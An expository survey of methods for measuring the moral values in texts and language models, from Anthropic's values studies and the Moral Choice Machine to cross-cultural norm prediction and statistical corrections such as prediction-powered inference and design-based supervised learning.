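Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make a subjective judgment. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to name the values that Claude's replies showed, in one to four words each. It produced 3,307 terms, ranging from "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, to rare ones such as "filial piety". These terms contain less information than a full norm, since a term like "transparency" names no action. Human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time, though this check may not reveal values that the model missed.

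The researchers also extracted 2,483 values from what users wrote. To protect privacy, they counted only values that users stated explicitly, while for Claude they also counted implied ones. They found no values from the user in 54.9% of conversations and none from Claude in 1.4%. The different rules could account for much of that gap, so we can't conclude from it that Claude is more concerned with values than its users are.

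Huang and colleagues grouped the terms by running *k*-means clustering on their embeddings. The program places *k* points among the terms, assigns each term to the nearest point, moves each point to the average position of its terms, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. This gave 266 small groups, which the researchers combined into 26 larger ones and then into five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values.

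The number of groups depends on the method. For a later study, Anthropic's researchers sorted the same 3,307 terms by hand into 339 groups. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to merge similar-sounding terms in an almost identical list, which only reduced it from 3,302 terms to 2,940. A count of thousands of values for an AI system may therefore be that high only because nobody merged the synonyms.

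The later study, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, appeared in July 2026. It covers 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three models and 20 languages. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation. The researchers statistically controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, then looked for values that tended to appear together. They summarised the patterns as four axes:

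- deference or caution
- warmth or rigor
- depth or brevity
- candor or execution (admitting uncertainty or delivering a polished result)

Claude's replies showed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and the most rigor in English and Russian. Among the models, Opus 4.7 leaned furthest toward caution, at 0.24 standard deviations from the overall average. If caution scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of its conversations were more cautious than the average conversation, a modest difference.

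The four axes capture only about 15% of the variation between conversations left after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, so a profile based on them leaves out the other 85%. The ends of an axis are also not always opposites, since depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation.

Reusing the 2025 terms also meant going back from free-text extraction to labelling from a fixed list, so the study had no label for any value that first appeared in the 2026 conversations. The terms are all in English, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may underrepresent ideas from other cultures.

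The labelling model, Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the three models studied. It may apply the same standards of honesty and caution as the other two, and so miss cases that an outsider would notice. The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed some labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The translations test whether a conversation's language affects the labels, but not whether Sonnet 4.6 is biased towards its own model family. The results match earlier descriptions of the models, but Anthropic wrote those too, so they are not independent confirmation.

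Using another developer's model to label the conversations would be a better test, but sending it private conversations could expose users' data. To avoid that, Anthropic could run another developer's open-weight model on its own computers and then compare the two sets of labels.

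## Asking a trained model what its corpus approves of

All the methods so far work through documents passage by passage. Some researchers instead query a language model that has already been trained on the documents. A language model learns which words and sentences tend to occur together, so if writers usually mention stealing alongside blame, the model should retain some of that association. A researcher can query it about any action, including one that no document judges directly.

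A trained model's answer leaves most of the judgment record empty. It includes a verdict on an action, but not the judgment's holder, its context or a quotation to check. Reporting bias also affects the answer, because the model can learn only from what people wrote.

### The Moral Choice Machine

Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues, in *The Moral Choice Machine* (2019), built an early version of this idea on the Universal Sentence Encoder. This model turns a sentence into an embedding of 512 numbers, and had learned from forums, question-and-answer sites, news pages and Wikipedia. A question and a fitting answer should have similar embeddings, so the machine scores an action as follows:

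1. Put the action into a question, such as "Should I murder people?"
2. Measure the cosine similarity between the question and "Yes, you should."
3. Measure the similarity between the question and "No, you should not."
4. Subtract the second similarity from the first.
5. Repeat with nine other questions and average the results.

For each question, the formula is:

score = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

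If the similarities were 0.30 for "yes" and 0.80 for "no" (invented figures), the score would be −0.50, which counts as disapproval.

The other questions begin "Is it okay to", "Shall I", "May I", "Is it allowed to", "Is it recommended to", "Is it desired to", "Is it polite to", "Is it good behaviour to" and "Is it exemplary to". Averaging over the questions makes the result depend less on any one wording, but it mixes deontic and evaluative judgments. For example, chewing gum in the street is allowed but not exemplary, and the average does not show that difference.

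To test the machine, Jentzsch and colleagues took lists of good and bad actions from a separate set of word embeddings trained on Google News. A program compared each verb's similarity to a list of positive words with its similarity to a list of negative words, then kept the 50 most positive verbs ("Dos") and 50 most negative ("Don'ts"). These are some of the machine's scores.

| Do | Score | Don't | Score |
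|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.35 | Harm | −0.73 |
| Cheer | 0.28 | Slander | −0.60 |
| Hug | 0.23 | Rot | −0.55 |
| Brunch | 0.23 | Murder | −0.52 |

The Dos averaged −0.01 and the Don'ts −0.37, so the machine clearly separated the two lists. But the dividing line was at about −0.2 instead of 0. Treating a negative score as a "no" would probably have rejected about half of the Dos.

The machine's scores correlated at 0.73 with the word-embedding scores, but the test included only verbs from the lists at the two extremes. The published averages and standard deviations imply that list membership alone would correlate with the machine's scores at about 0.72. The result therefore shows that the machine can tell the lists apart, but not that it can rank the actions within them. Both sets of scores also came from text, and no person judged the actions.

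The lists also seem to capture pleasantness more than morality. Brunch is enjoyable but not virtuous, and rotting is disgusting but not worse than murder. "Exculpate" appeared among the Don'ts, presumably because writers use it when discussing crimes. Jentzsch and colleagues compared the lists with a sentiment lexicon and took the close match as confirmation, but the lists would also match closely if they measured sentiment.

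Another problem with a list of single verbs is that "kill" gets one score, although killing people is a crime and killing time is harmless. Because the machine compares whole sentences, it can also score longer phrases. *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020), an extension of the original paper, reports that "kill time" scored positive and "kill people" negative. This shows that the machine takes account of a verb's object, at least in a common idiom, but not that it could judge a combination that writers rarely discuss.

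### A moral direction in BERT

People's judgments also depend heavily on such details. For *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) asked 29 students 117 yes-or-no questions about actions. Some questions used a bare verb, such as "love", and others added context, as in "love my parents". The context significantly changed the share of students who answered "yes".

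The paper, which appeared in a journal in 2022, also replaced the pairs of answers with a simpler calculation. The researchers took verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help", put each into several questions, and averaged the embeddings that a version of the language model BERT produced for them. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. The good actions lay toward one end of this direction and the bad ones toward the other, so the researchers called it the moral direction, *m*. The score of any phrase is the position of its embedding, *u*, along that direction:

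score = *u* · *m*

This example uses two invented numbers per embedding instead of hundreds. If *m* is (0.8, 0.6) and "return a lost wallet" has the embedding (0.5, 0.5), the score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. If "steal a bicycle" has the embedding (−0.6, −0.2), its score is −0.60. Schramowski and colleagues rescaled the real scores so that "kill people", the most extreme phrase, got −1.

BERT's moral direction accounted for 25.6% of the variation among the verbs. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that this is fairly low, but found that the other main directions had little to do with right and wrong. In the Universal Sentence Encoder, the strongest direction accounted for 12.1% and the next for 7.9%, so no single direction stood out. The researchers also report that BERT's scores correlated strongly with the answers of two groups of people, one local and one recruited online.

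Like the earlier method, this one may partly measure pleasantness, because the researchers chose their starting verbs from the results of the 2019 paper. A score on a single line also can't show whether people disagree. BERT scored having a gun negatively even when the phrase added "to defend myself", a case on which people were divided. Because BERT had learned mainly from English books and Wikipedia, its scores reflect the people who wrote those texts. Unlike the later system Delphi, it was not trained on labelled moral judgments.

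### Comparing models of different periods

If a model reflects its corpus, models trained on texts from different periods should show how moral views have changed. In their 2020 paper, Schramowski and colleagues retrained the Universal Sentence Encoder on books from different centuries, going back to 1510, and on news from different years. They also used the Bible and the constitutions of 193 countries. They asked each retrained model the same questions and found that the scores for both single verbs and longer phrases changed with the texts.

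Embeddings from separately trained models are not directly comparable, because the same position can mean different things in each model. This design avoids the problem because researchers calculate the similarity between a question and its answer within each period's model, and then compare those similarities.

A change in score over time is harder to interpret. If the score for "discriminate" falls from 1850 to 2000, people may have come to condemn unequal treatment, but the verb also once mainly meant telling things apart, and the kinds of people who published changed too. Retraining can blur the comparison further, because a model that starts with modern associations may keep some of them after retraining on old books. Researchers can check whether the verb's meaning changed by looking at which words lie closest to it in each period and by reading some of the sentences that contain it.

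A newer example is Talkie, a language model trained only on texts published before 1931. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) describes how *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey questionnaire. One item states that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. *The Economist* placed the models on a map with two axes. One axis runs from prioritizing economic and physical security to tolerance and self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values.

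Talkie was the only model outside the half of the map associated with tolerance and self-expression, and its answers were more conservative and less secular than the others'. This would be expected if training on old texts gave a model old values, but one model is weak evidence. Talkie was still less traditional than the present-day populations of Latin American and African countries.

### Predicting everyday norms in the United States

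A researcher can skip the embeddings and ask a model directly how people would judge an action. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested this on 555 scenarios, pairing each of 37 behaviours, such as singing, flirting and reading, with each of 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario.

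The researchers asked each model to estimate the average American rating, repeated the question five times and averaged the answers. They then calculated how far each model and each participant was from the participants' average.

| Model | Average error, in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat when rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
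| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the participants could choose only whole numbers. Even so, GPT-4.5 was closer to the average than 553 of the 555 people. These models had learned a great deal about norms that people seldom write down, which is surprising because reporting bias should hide much of that information. Some of this knowledge may have come from psychology research, since researchers first published ratings of this kind in 1974.

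However, the models predicted an average rating, while the participants gave their own ratings. Suppose half of a group rates kissing on a bus 3 and the other half rates it 7. The average is 5, so every member has an error of 2, despite having reported their own view perfectly. A model that predicts 5 has no error, although nobody in the group gave that rating. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely estimating a shared standard. They suggest that a future study ask people to predict the average too.

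Some of the models' errors were large. Participants gave reading in church an average of 6.4, probably because they thought of hymn books and scripture, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Claude Sonnet 4 underestimated reading in class by 5.7 points. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema too low, perhaps because "mumble" usually sounds negative, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk during a film. The models' errors were also correlated, at 0.29 to 0.60 between pairs of models. Averaging several models would therefore remove only part of the error, and agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

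### Why correlation is not agreement

GPT-5's estimates followed the pattern of the human ratings more closely than GPT-4.5's, explaining 91% of the variation compared with 89%, but their average error was larger. This can happen because correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together in proportion. These invented ratings, on the same scale from 0 to 9, are an extreme case.

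| Scenario | People's average | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shouting in a library | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| Whistling in a lift | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Eating on a bus | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Singing in a park | 7 | 8 | +1 |

Each estimate is 4.5 plus half of the people's average, so the correlation is 1. But every estimate is wrong, by an average of 2.5 points. The model also places all four actions in the acceptable half of the scale, while people put shouting and whistling in the unacceptable half.

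A high correlation is enough to rank actions from least to most acceptable. A researcher who wants to say how strongly people approve of an action also needs a small average error, and one who wants to say whether they approve at all needs estimates on the right side of the midpoint. The Moral Choice Machine's scores separated Dos from Don'ts but did not meet this last requirement, because their zero point was in the wrong place.

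Correlations across behaviors and correlations across countries also measure different abilities. A model can correctly predict that people in Japan and Brazil both prefer laughing at a party to fighting in church, yet fail to predict which country is more tolerant of laughing in church.

### Differences between countries

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate the average rating of each of 150 scenarios in each of 90 societies. They compared the estimates with a survey of 25,422 people in those societies, who rated the scenarios from −2.5 to +2.5.

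| Model | Estimated differences between societies, as a share of the measured differences | Correlation across societies | Average error within a society, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The first column of figures compares standard deviations. If a survey found that societies typically differed by 1 point on a scenario, GPT-5's estimates would typically differ by about half a point. The second column gives the correlation, averaged over the scenarios, that measures how well each model identified which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised these correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

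Trying to fix the first problem by stretching the estimates until societies differed by the right amount would make the estimates less accurate. When estimates correlate at only 0.27 with the truth, the spread that minimises squared error is 27% of the true spread, and GPT-5's was already 49%. Going by these averages, the models' estimates already differed too much between societies, given how weakly they correlated with the truth.

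The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Accuracy was highest for the behaviours that survey participants most often called vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity, which would be consistent with reporting bias. But the survey covered only 15 behaviours, so this explanation is tentative.

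About 70% of the benchmark's participants were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. That probably doesn't explain the result. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students, its answers correlated with the students' ratings at 0.30, hardly better than the 0.28 for the general question.

These findings are compatible with the American study. Some behaviours are much more acceptable than others almost everywhere, so a model can do fairly well in each country by giving similar answers for every country. Such estimates are useful for guessing which actions a society accepts, but they show little about how it differs from its neighbours.

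A study of broader moral values found that language models erred in a consistent direction. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to answer a moral questionnaire as the average person in each of 48 countries. The questionnaire measures six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. One purity item, which the researchers quote in La Nación, states that people should treat the body as a temple.

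The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's age and sex distribution, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*. They measured the gap for each country as a distance across the six values:

distance = √(sum of (model − people)² over the six values)

If a model were 0.5 points too high on care, 0.5 too low on purity and right on the other four, the distance would be √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. The distance is zero only when all six averages match, whereas a correlation can be perfect even when they differ.

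The distances were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They also tended to put too much weight on care and too little on purity. Dolan reports that the underestimates persisted when the researchers surveyed 4,666 more people in nine countries and questioned the models in the local languages. A second questionnaire, based on the theory of morality as cooperation, gave a similar pattern across 63 countries.

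Some of the gap in overall moral concern could come from how people use questionnaires. If people in one country are more likely to choose "strongly agree" whatever the statement, they will seem more concerned about all six values, and a model that doesn't reproduce this habit will seem to underestimate their moral concern. This habit could not easily explain why the models' scores were too high on care but too low on purity. The main sample was also recruited online, so it may overrepresent educated and well-connected people.

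The researchers queried the three GPT models in 2024 and say in La Nación that it is unclear whether newer models show the same pattern. Eriksson and colleagues found that models from 2025 and 2026 still had trouble with differences between countries, though their study looked at everyday manners rather than broad values.

### Why a chatbot's answers do not describe its corpus

Even if a chatbot predicted every survey result perfectly, its answers would not summarize its training text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge corpus, then train it further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its answers. The later training changes how the model responds to moral questions without changing the corpus.

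Suppose that, among the passages in a corpus that judge eating horse meat, 70% condemn it and 30% accept it. After the first stage of training, a model asked to complete the sentence "Eating horse meat is" might produce condemnation roughly 70% of the time. If its developers then train it to be even-handed, it may reply every time that people disagree, and a researcher can no longer recover the 70% from its replies.

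*The Economist*'s test suggests that chatbots can be far from ordinary opinion. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash went beyond even Sweden, which Il Post describes as the country most attentive to social and environmental issues. Models from American, Chinese and French companies were all in the same half of the map. Later training may have caused this, but so may the training data, because people who write a lot online may hold more liberal views than their neighbours. Mohammad Atari, a co-author of the 48-country study, told Dolan that the data and the way developers adapt models for use as chatbots probably both contribute. Comparing the same model before and after its later training would help separate the two effects.

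The result also depends on what the researcher asks. *AI Psychometrics* gave several older models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and recorded their own answers, which put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans' answers did. The 48-country study asked GPT models to predict other people's answers, and they underestimated purity. The two results are compatible because the tasks were different, and neither result measures the corpus.

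Small changes to a prompt can reverse a model's answer. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 reported its political orientation more than 1,000 times. With the options in their original order, it chose "strongly conservative", the last option, 99.6% of the time. With the order reversed, it chose "strongly liberal", which was now last, 99.3% of the time. GPT-3.5 is long outdated, but Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that models from several developers answered "no" to moral dilemmas more often than "yes", even when the situations were logically identical. A method that relies on questions like "Is it okay to…?" could therefore produce a different verdict if it asked "Is it wrong to…?" instead.

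Open questions avoid lists of options but make the answers harder to compare. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which a panel of guests advises listeners, and compares the panel's advice with that of chatbots. One language model extracted the actions that each response recommended or advised against, and another matched those that meant the same thing. One measure is the share of matched actions on which the chatbot and the panel gave the same verdict, so agreeing on two out of three gives a score of 2/3. A fairly small model from the French company Mistral agreed with the panels more than GPT-5 did. However, the panels are an imperfect stand-in for Danish opinion, since guests may avoid saying anything controversial on national radio.

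The language of the prompt also affects a model's answers, but using a society's own language does not make those answers a reliable measure of its views. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in the languages of 16 societies. Errors fell by only 0.02 to 0.11 points, and the estimated differences between societies remained too small. Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) likewise found that a model's moral evaluations varied with the language of the prompt but did not preserve the differences between countries.

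Leaving out the country doesn't produce a neutral answer either. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States was second closest. The ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th in similarity among the 90 societies.

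A researcher questioning a corpus through a model should therefore use one that has had no chatbot training, and ideally train it on that corpus alone. It also helps to record the probability the model gives each possible answer, because it may write "wrong" whether it gives that answer 55% or 99%. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) scores models both from such probabilities and from the ratings they write. Asking each question in several forms, including its opposite, shows how much the answer depends on the wording. If the answer matters, the researcher still has to go back to the documents, since only they show who made the judgment and how many others shared it.

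## Checking the output and correcting the counts

Researchers also need to check extracted judgment records against the documents, because every step of extraction introduces errors and a single error can make a record wrong.

### How errors multiply

Suppose a project produces each record in four steps, with these invented accuracies.

| Step | Right at this step | Right at every step so far |
|---|---|---|
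| Find a passage that judges an action | 90% | 90% |
| Extract the action | 70% | 63% |
| Identify the holder and stance | 85% | 54% |
| Label the value | 80% | 43% |

If errors in the four fields are independent, the accuracies multiply (0.90 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.43), so fewer than half of the records are right in every field. In practice, a confusing passage often causes several mistakes at once. The share of fully correct records could range from 25%, if no record contained more than one error, to 70%, if the errors overlapped as much as possible.

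An early mistake can also cause later ones. In their survey of event extraction, Li and colleagues explain that if a program picks the wrong trigger, it will then look for the participants of the wrong event, and no later step can repair this. *Title2Event* (2022), a test on Chinese news headlines, found that three models extracted participants about 20% better when given the correct triggers. Checking a sample of complete records is therefore safer than multiplying published accuracy figures.

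A total is wrong when errors in one direction outnumber errors in the other, so the share of faulty records does not show how far off the total is. If a program labels 100 supporters as opponents and 100 opponents as supporters, 200 records are wrong but both totals are right.

### Correcting a share for known error rates

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 passages condemn an action, and a classifier has a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10%. It correctly flags 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. It therefore flags 170 passages, or 17%, although the true share is 10%.

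Suppose a second corpus also has a true share of 10% but contains more sarcasm, which raises the false positive rate to 20%. The classifier finds 80 true cases and wrongly flags 180 others, so it reports 26%. A researcher comparing the two corpora would see a difference of 9 percentage points that does not exist.

If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

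true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

The corrected share is (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 for the first corpus and (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.60 for the second, which both equal 10%. Applying the first corpus's error rates to the second would give 23%, so the researcher has to estimate the rates separately for each corpus.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the classifier's error rates. If the measured share is lower than the estimated false positive rate, the corrected share is negative (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the classifier is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. With both error rates at 40%, the denominator is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so an error of 1 point in the measured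 share becomes an error of 5 points in the corrected share.

Small samples also make comparisons uncertain. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared two conditions in a test of language models. An automatic scorer put the difference between them at 11.3 percentage points. Correcting each condition with the scorer's error rates for that condition reduced the difference to 3.2 points, but with only 48 checked items per condition, the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7. The corrected figure was probably closer to the truth, but it was too uncertain to show which condition scored higher.

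### Why high accuracy is not enough

A very accurate classifier can still distort a comparison if most of its errors are in one group. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 medical records to estimate how much a drug raises the risk of a side effect. The true effect was 1.0 on their scale.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
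| Misses more side effects in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Random errors pulled the estimate toward zero. Annotators whose errors were uneven distorted it more, even though they were right more often. A stance model that misreads simple writing could similarly distort a comparison of teenagers with their parents.

Yang and Wang found a similar problem in real data. They had eight language models score pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. Every model's scores showed a benefit from the programme, but the estimated effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the original human scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not produce the closest estimate.

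### Drawing a sample for people to code

The best protection is a random sample that people code by hand:

1. List every text in the corpus, including those the program rejected.
2. Choose texts with a random number generator, and record each text's chance of selection.
3. Have at least two people code the texts from written instructions, without seeing the program's labels.
4. Turn their answers into reference labels, using a rule for disagreements that was fixed in advance.
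5. Compare the reference labels with the program's labels for the same texts.

Coding only the texts that the program flagged would reveal its false positives but none of its misses.

Suppose a program labels 30% of 100,000 posts as condemning an action. People code a random sample of 400 posts. The program labels 29% of the sample as condemning, and the people label 21%. The program is therefore 8 points too high in the sample, and the researcher subtracts those 8 points from its total:

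corrected share = machine share overall + (human share in sample − machine share in sample)

= 30% + (21% − 29%) = 22%

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops the method for averages, regression coefficients and other quantities. It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the machine's errors.

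The researcher could also ignore the program and report the human figure of 21%. But the program flagged slightly fewer posts in the sample than in the whole corpus, which suggests the sample contains slightly too few condemnations by chance. The correction adjusts for this, and how much it helps depends on how often the program and the people agree. Here is one possible breakdown of the sample.

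| | People: condemns | People: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: condemns | 74 | 42 | 116 |
| Program: does not | 10 | 274 | 284 |
| Total | 84 | 316 | 400 |

The 95% margin of error is about 4.0 points with the human labels alone and about 3.5 with the corrected estimate. This is a useful but modest gain, equivalent to coding roughly 530 posts by hand instead of 400. The program and the people disagree on 13% of the posts. If they disagreed on more than about 17%, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the human labels alone.

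*PPI++* (2023) solves that problem by giving the program's labels less weight when they are poor. In this example, the estimate becomes 21% + λ × (30% − 29%), where λ is close to 0 for a useless program.

The older formula uses error rates from the same table. The program missed 10 of 84 condemnations and wrongly flagged 42 of the other 316 posts, which again gives a corrected share of 22%. A researcher can reuse those error rates on another corpus only by assuming that they stay the same. Prediction-powered inference avoids that assumption but requires a new human-labeled sample for each corpus.

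When judgments are rare, a simple random sample wastes effort on irrelevant texts. The researcher can instead code 200 of the 30,000 flagged posts and 200 of the 70,000 others. If people find condemnation in 128 of the first group (64%) and 7 of the second (3.5%), the overall share is 0.3 × 64% + 0.7 × 3.5%, or about 22%. Dividing all 135 cases by 400 would give 34%, which is too high because flagged posts make up half the sample but only 30% of all posts.

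### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to explain judgments as well as count them, for example by testing whether older writers condemn an action more often. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced, extends the correction to this kind of analysis. It gives each text a corrected label, Ỹ:

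Ỹᵢ = ĝᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − ĝᵢ)

- ĝᵢ is the predicted label of text *i*.
- Yᵢ is the human label.
- Rᵢ is 1 if people coded the text and 0 if they did not.
- πᵢ is the text's chance of being chosen for coding.

The prediction ĝᵢ comes from a second model, trained on the hand-coded texts to predict the human label from the machine label and other information. The researcher divides the corpus into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model is tested on its own training examples.

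If people code 100 texts chosen at random from 10,000, π is 0.01. For a text that nobody coded, Ỹ is the prediction, say 0.7. If people coded a text with the same prediction and found no condemnation, Ỹ is 0.7 + 100 × (0 − 0.7), or −69.3. This value makes no sense as a label for one text, but each coded text represents 100 texts, and the corrections give the right answer on average. The researcher then uses Ỹ in place of the true label in a regression on the writer's age or any other variable.

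The method works even if the machine labels are badly biased, as long as every text has a known chance of selection, π, above zero. The researcher can sample flagged texts more heavily because dividing by π corrects for the oversampling.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains that DSL and prediction-powered inference both use human labels to correct predictions, but differ in how they sample texts, train the predictor and improve precision. They give the same estimate in the simplest case, where ĝ is the program's own label and every post has the same chance of selection. In the example above, the average of Ỹ would then be 30% + (21% − 29%), or 22%.

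Egami and colleagues tested DSL on datasets of about 500 texts, using 100 human labels and labels from Flan-UL2, an older language model. The last three columns show the typical error, in percentage points, in the estimated share of a category.

| Task | Machine accuracy | Machine labels only | 100 human labels only | DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
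| Figurative language | 64% | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

DSL removed nearly all of the bias but was only slightly more precise than the human labels alone. On emotion, the machine labels had the smallest typical error, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the true share only 67% of the time, so a researcher relying on them would have been too confident.

The gain can be much larger in other settings. *LUCID* (2026) used DSL to study the individual steps in language models' solutions to maths problems. With 200 expert labels, DSL's error was less than a seventh of the error from the expert labels alone. The advantage disappeared at about 1,200 labels, and with several thousand, the expert labels alone did slightly better. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) also found that DSL's performance varied between datasets,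 and could not identify why it did badly on some of them.

Neither method can correct mistakes in the human labels. If coders overlook appeals to purity, the corrected total will be too low as well.

### The LLM hacking study

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often machine labels lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They define "LLM hacking" as any false conclusion, accidental or deliberate, that results from how a researcher set up a large language model (LLM).

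The study covered 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including stance, hate speech and political ideology. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with each set of machine labels, and counted a conclusion based on machine labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

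The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses.

| Labels from | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so the share of wrong conclusions in a particular field could be higher or lower. The risk varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some ideology and framing tasks. Even when GPT-4o correctly found an effect, its estimate of the effect's size was within 10% of the true value only 2.7% of the time.

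Accurate labels reduced the risk but did not remove it. In one task, the risk was still 50% with labels that had an F1 of 0.93. The error rate was highest, approaching 70%, for results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.05). The risk was not clearly related to how well human annotators agreed.

Prompt design seemed to matter very little. In a regression that predicted when conclusions would be wrong, whether the prompt included examples accounted for 0.1% of the explained variation, and whether its instructions were detailed or brief accounted for 0.01%. The labels' F1 accounted for 7.7% and the task for 20.8%. But the regression explained only 15% of the total variation, and if a better prompt raised F1, that benefit would have counted toward F1's share rather than the prompt's.

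Prompts mattered much more when the researchers searched for a setup that gave a chosen answer. By choosing among the 18 models and their prompts, they could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, hide 98% of the real differences, and reverse 68% of them. Even with only the seven best models, they could produce false positives for 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference. A dishonest researcher could report only the setup that gave the result they wanted, and readers would have no way to tell.

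Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. Combining human and machine labels without a statistical correction left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. DSL and a related method, confidence-driven inference, lowered it to roughly the level of human labels alone, but the share of real effects they missed was up to 60 percentage points higher than with the uncorrected mixture. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower than any method that used a language model.

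That trade-off arises partly because a corrected estimate has a wider confidence interval to reflect its real uncertainty, which makes a small effect less likely to count as significant. The study also counted an effect as real if it was significant with all the human labels, and any analysis based on a small sample of those labels will miss some of these effects. For a researcher who wants to claim a new difference between two groups, missing a real difference is usually less harmful than reporting a false one.

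### Replies and newer models

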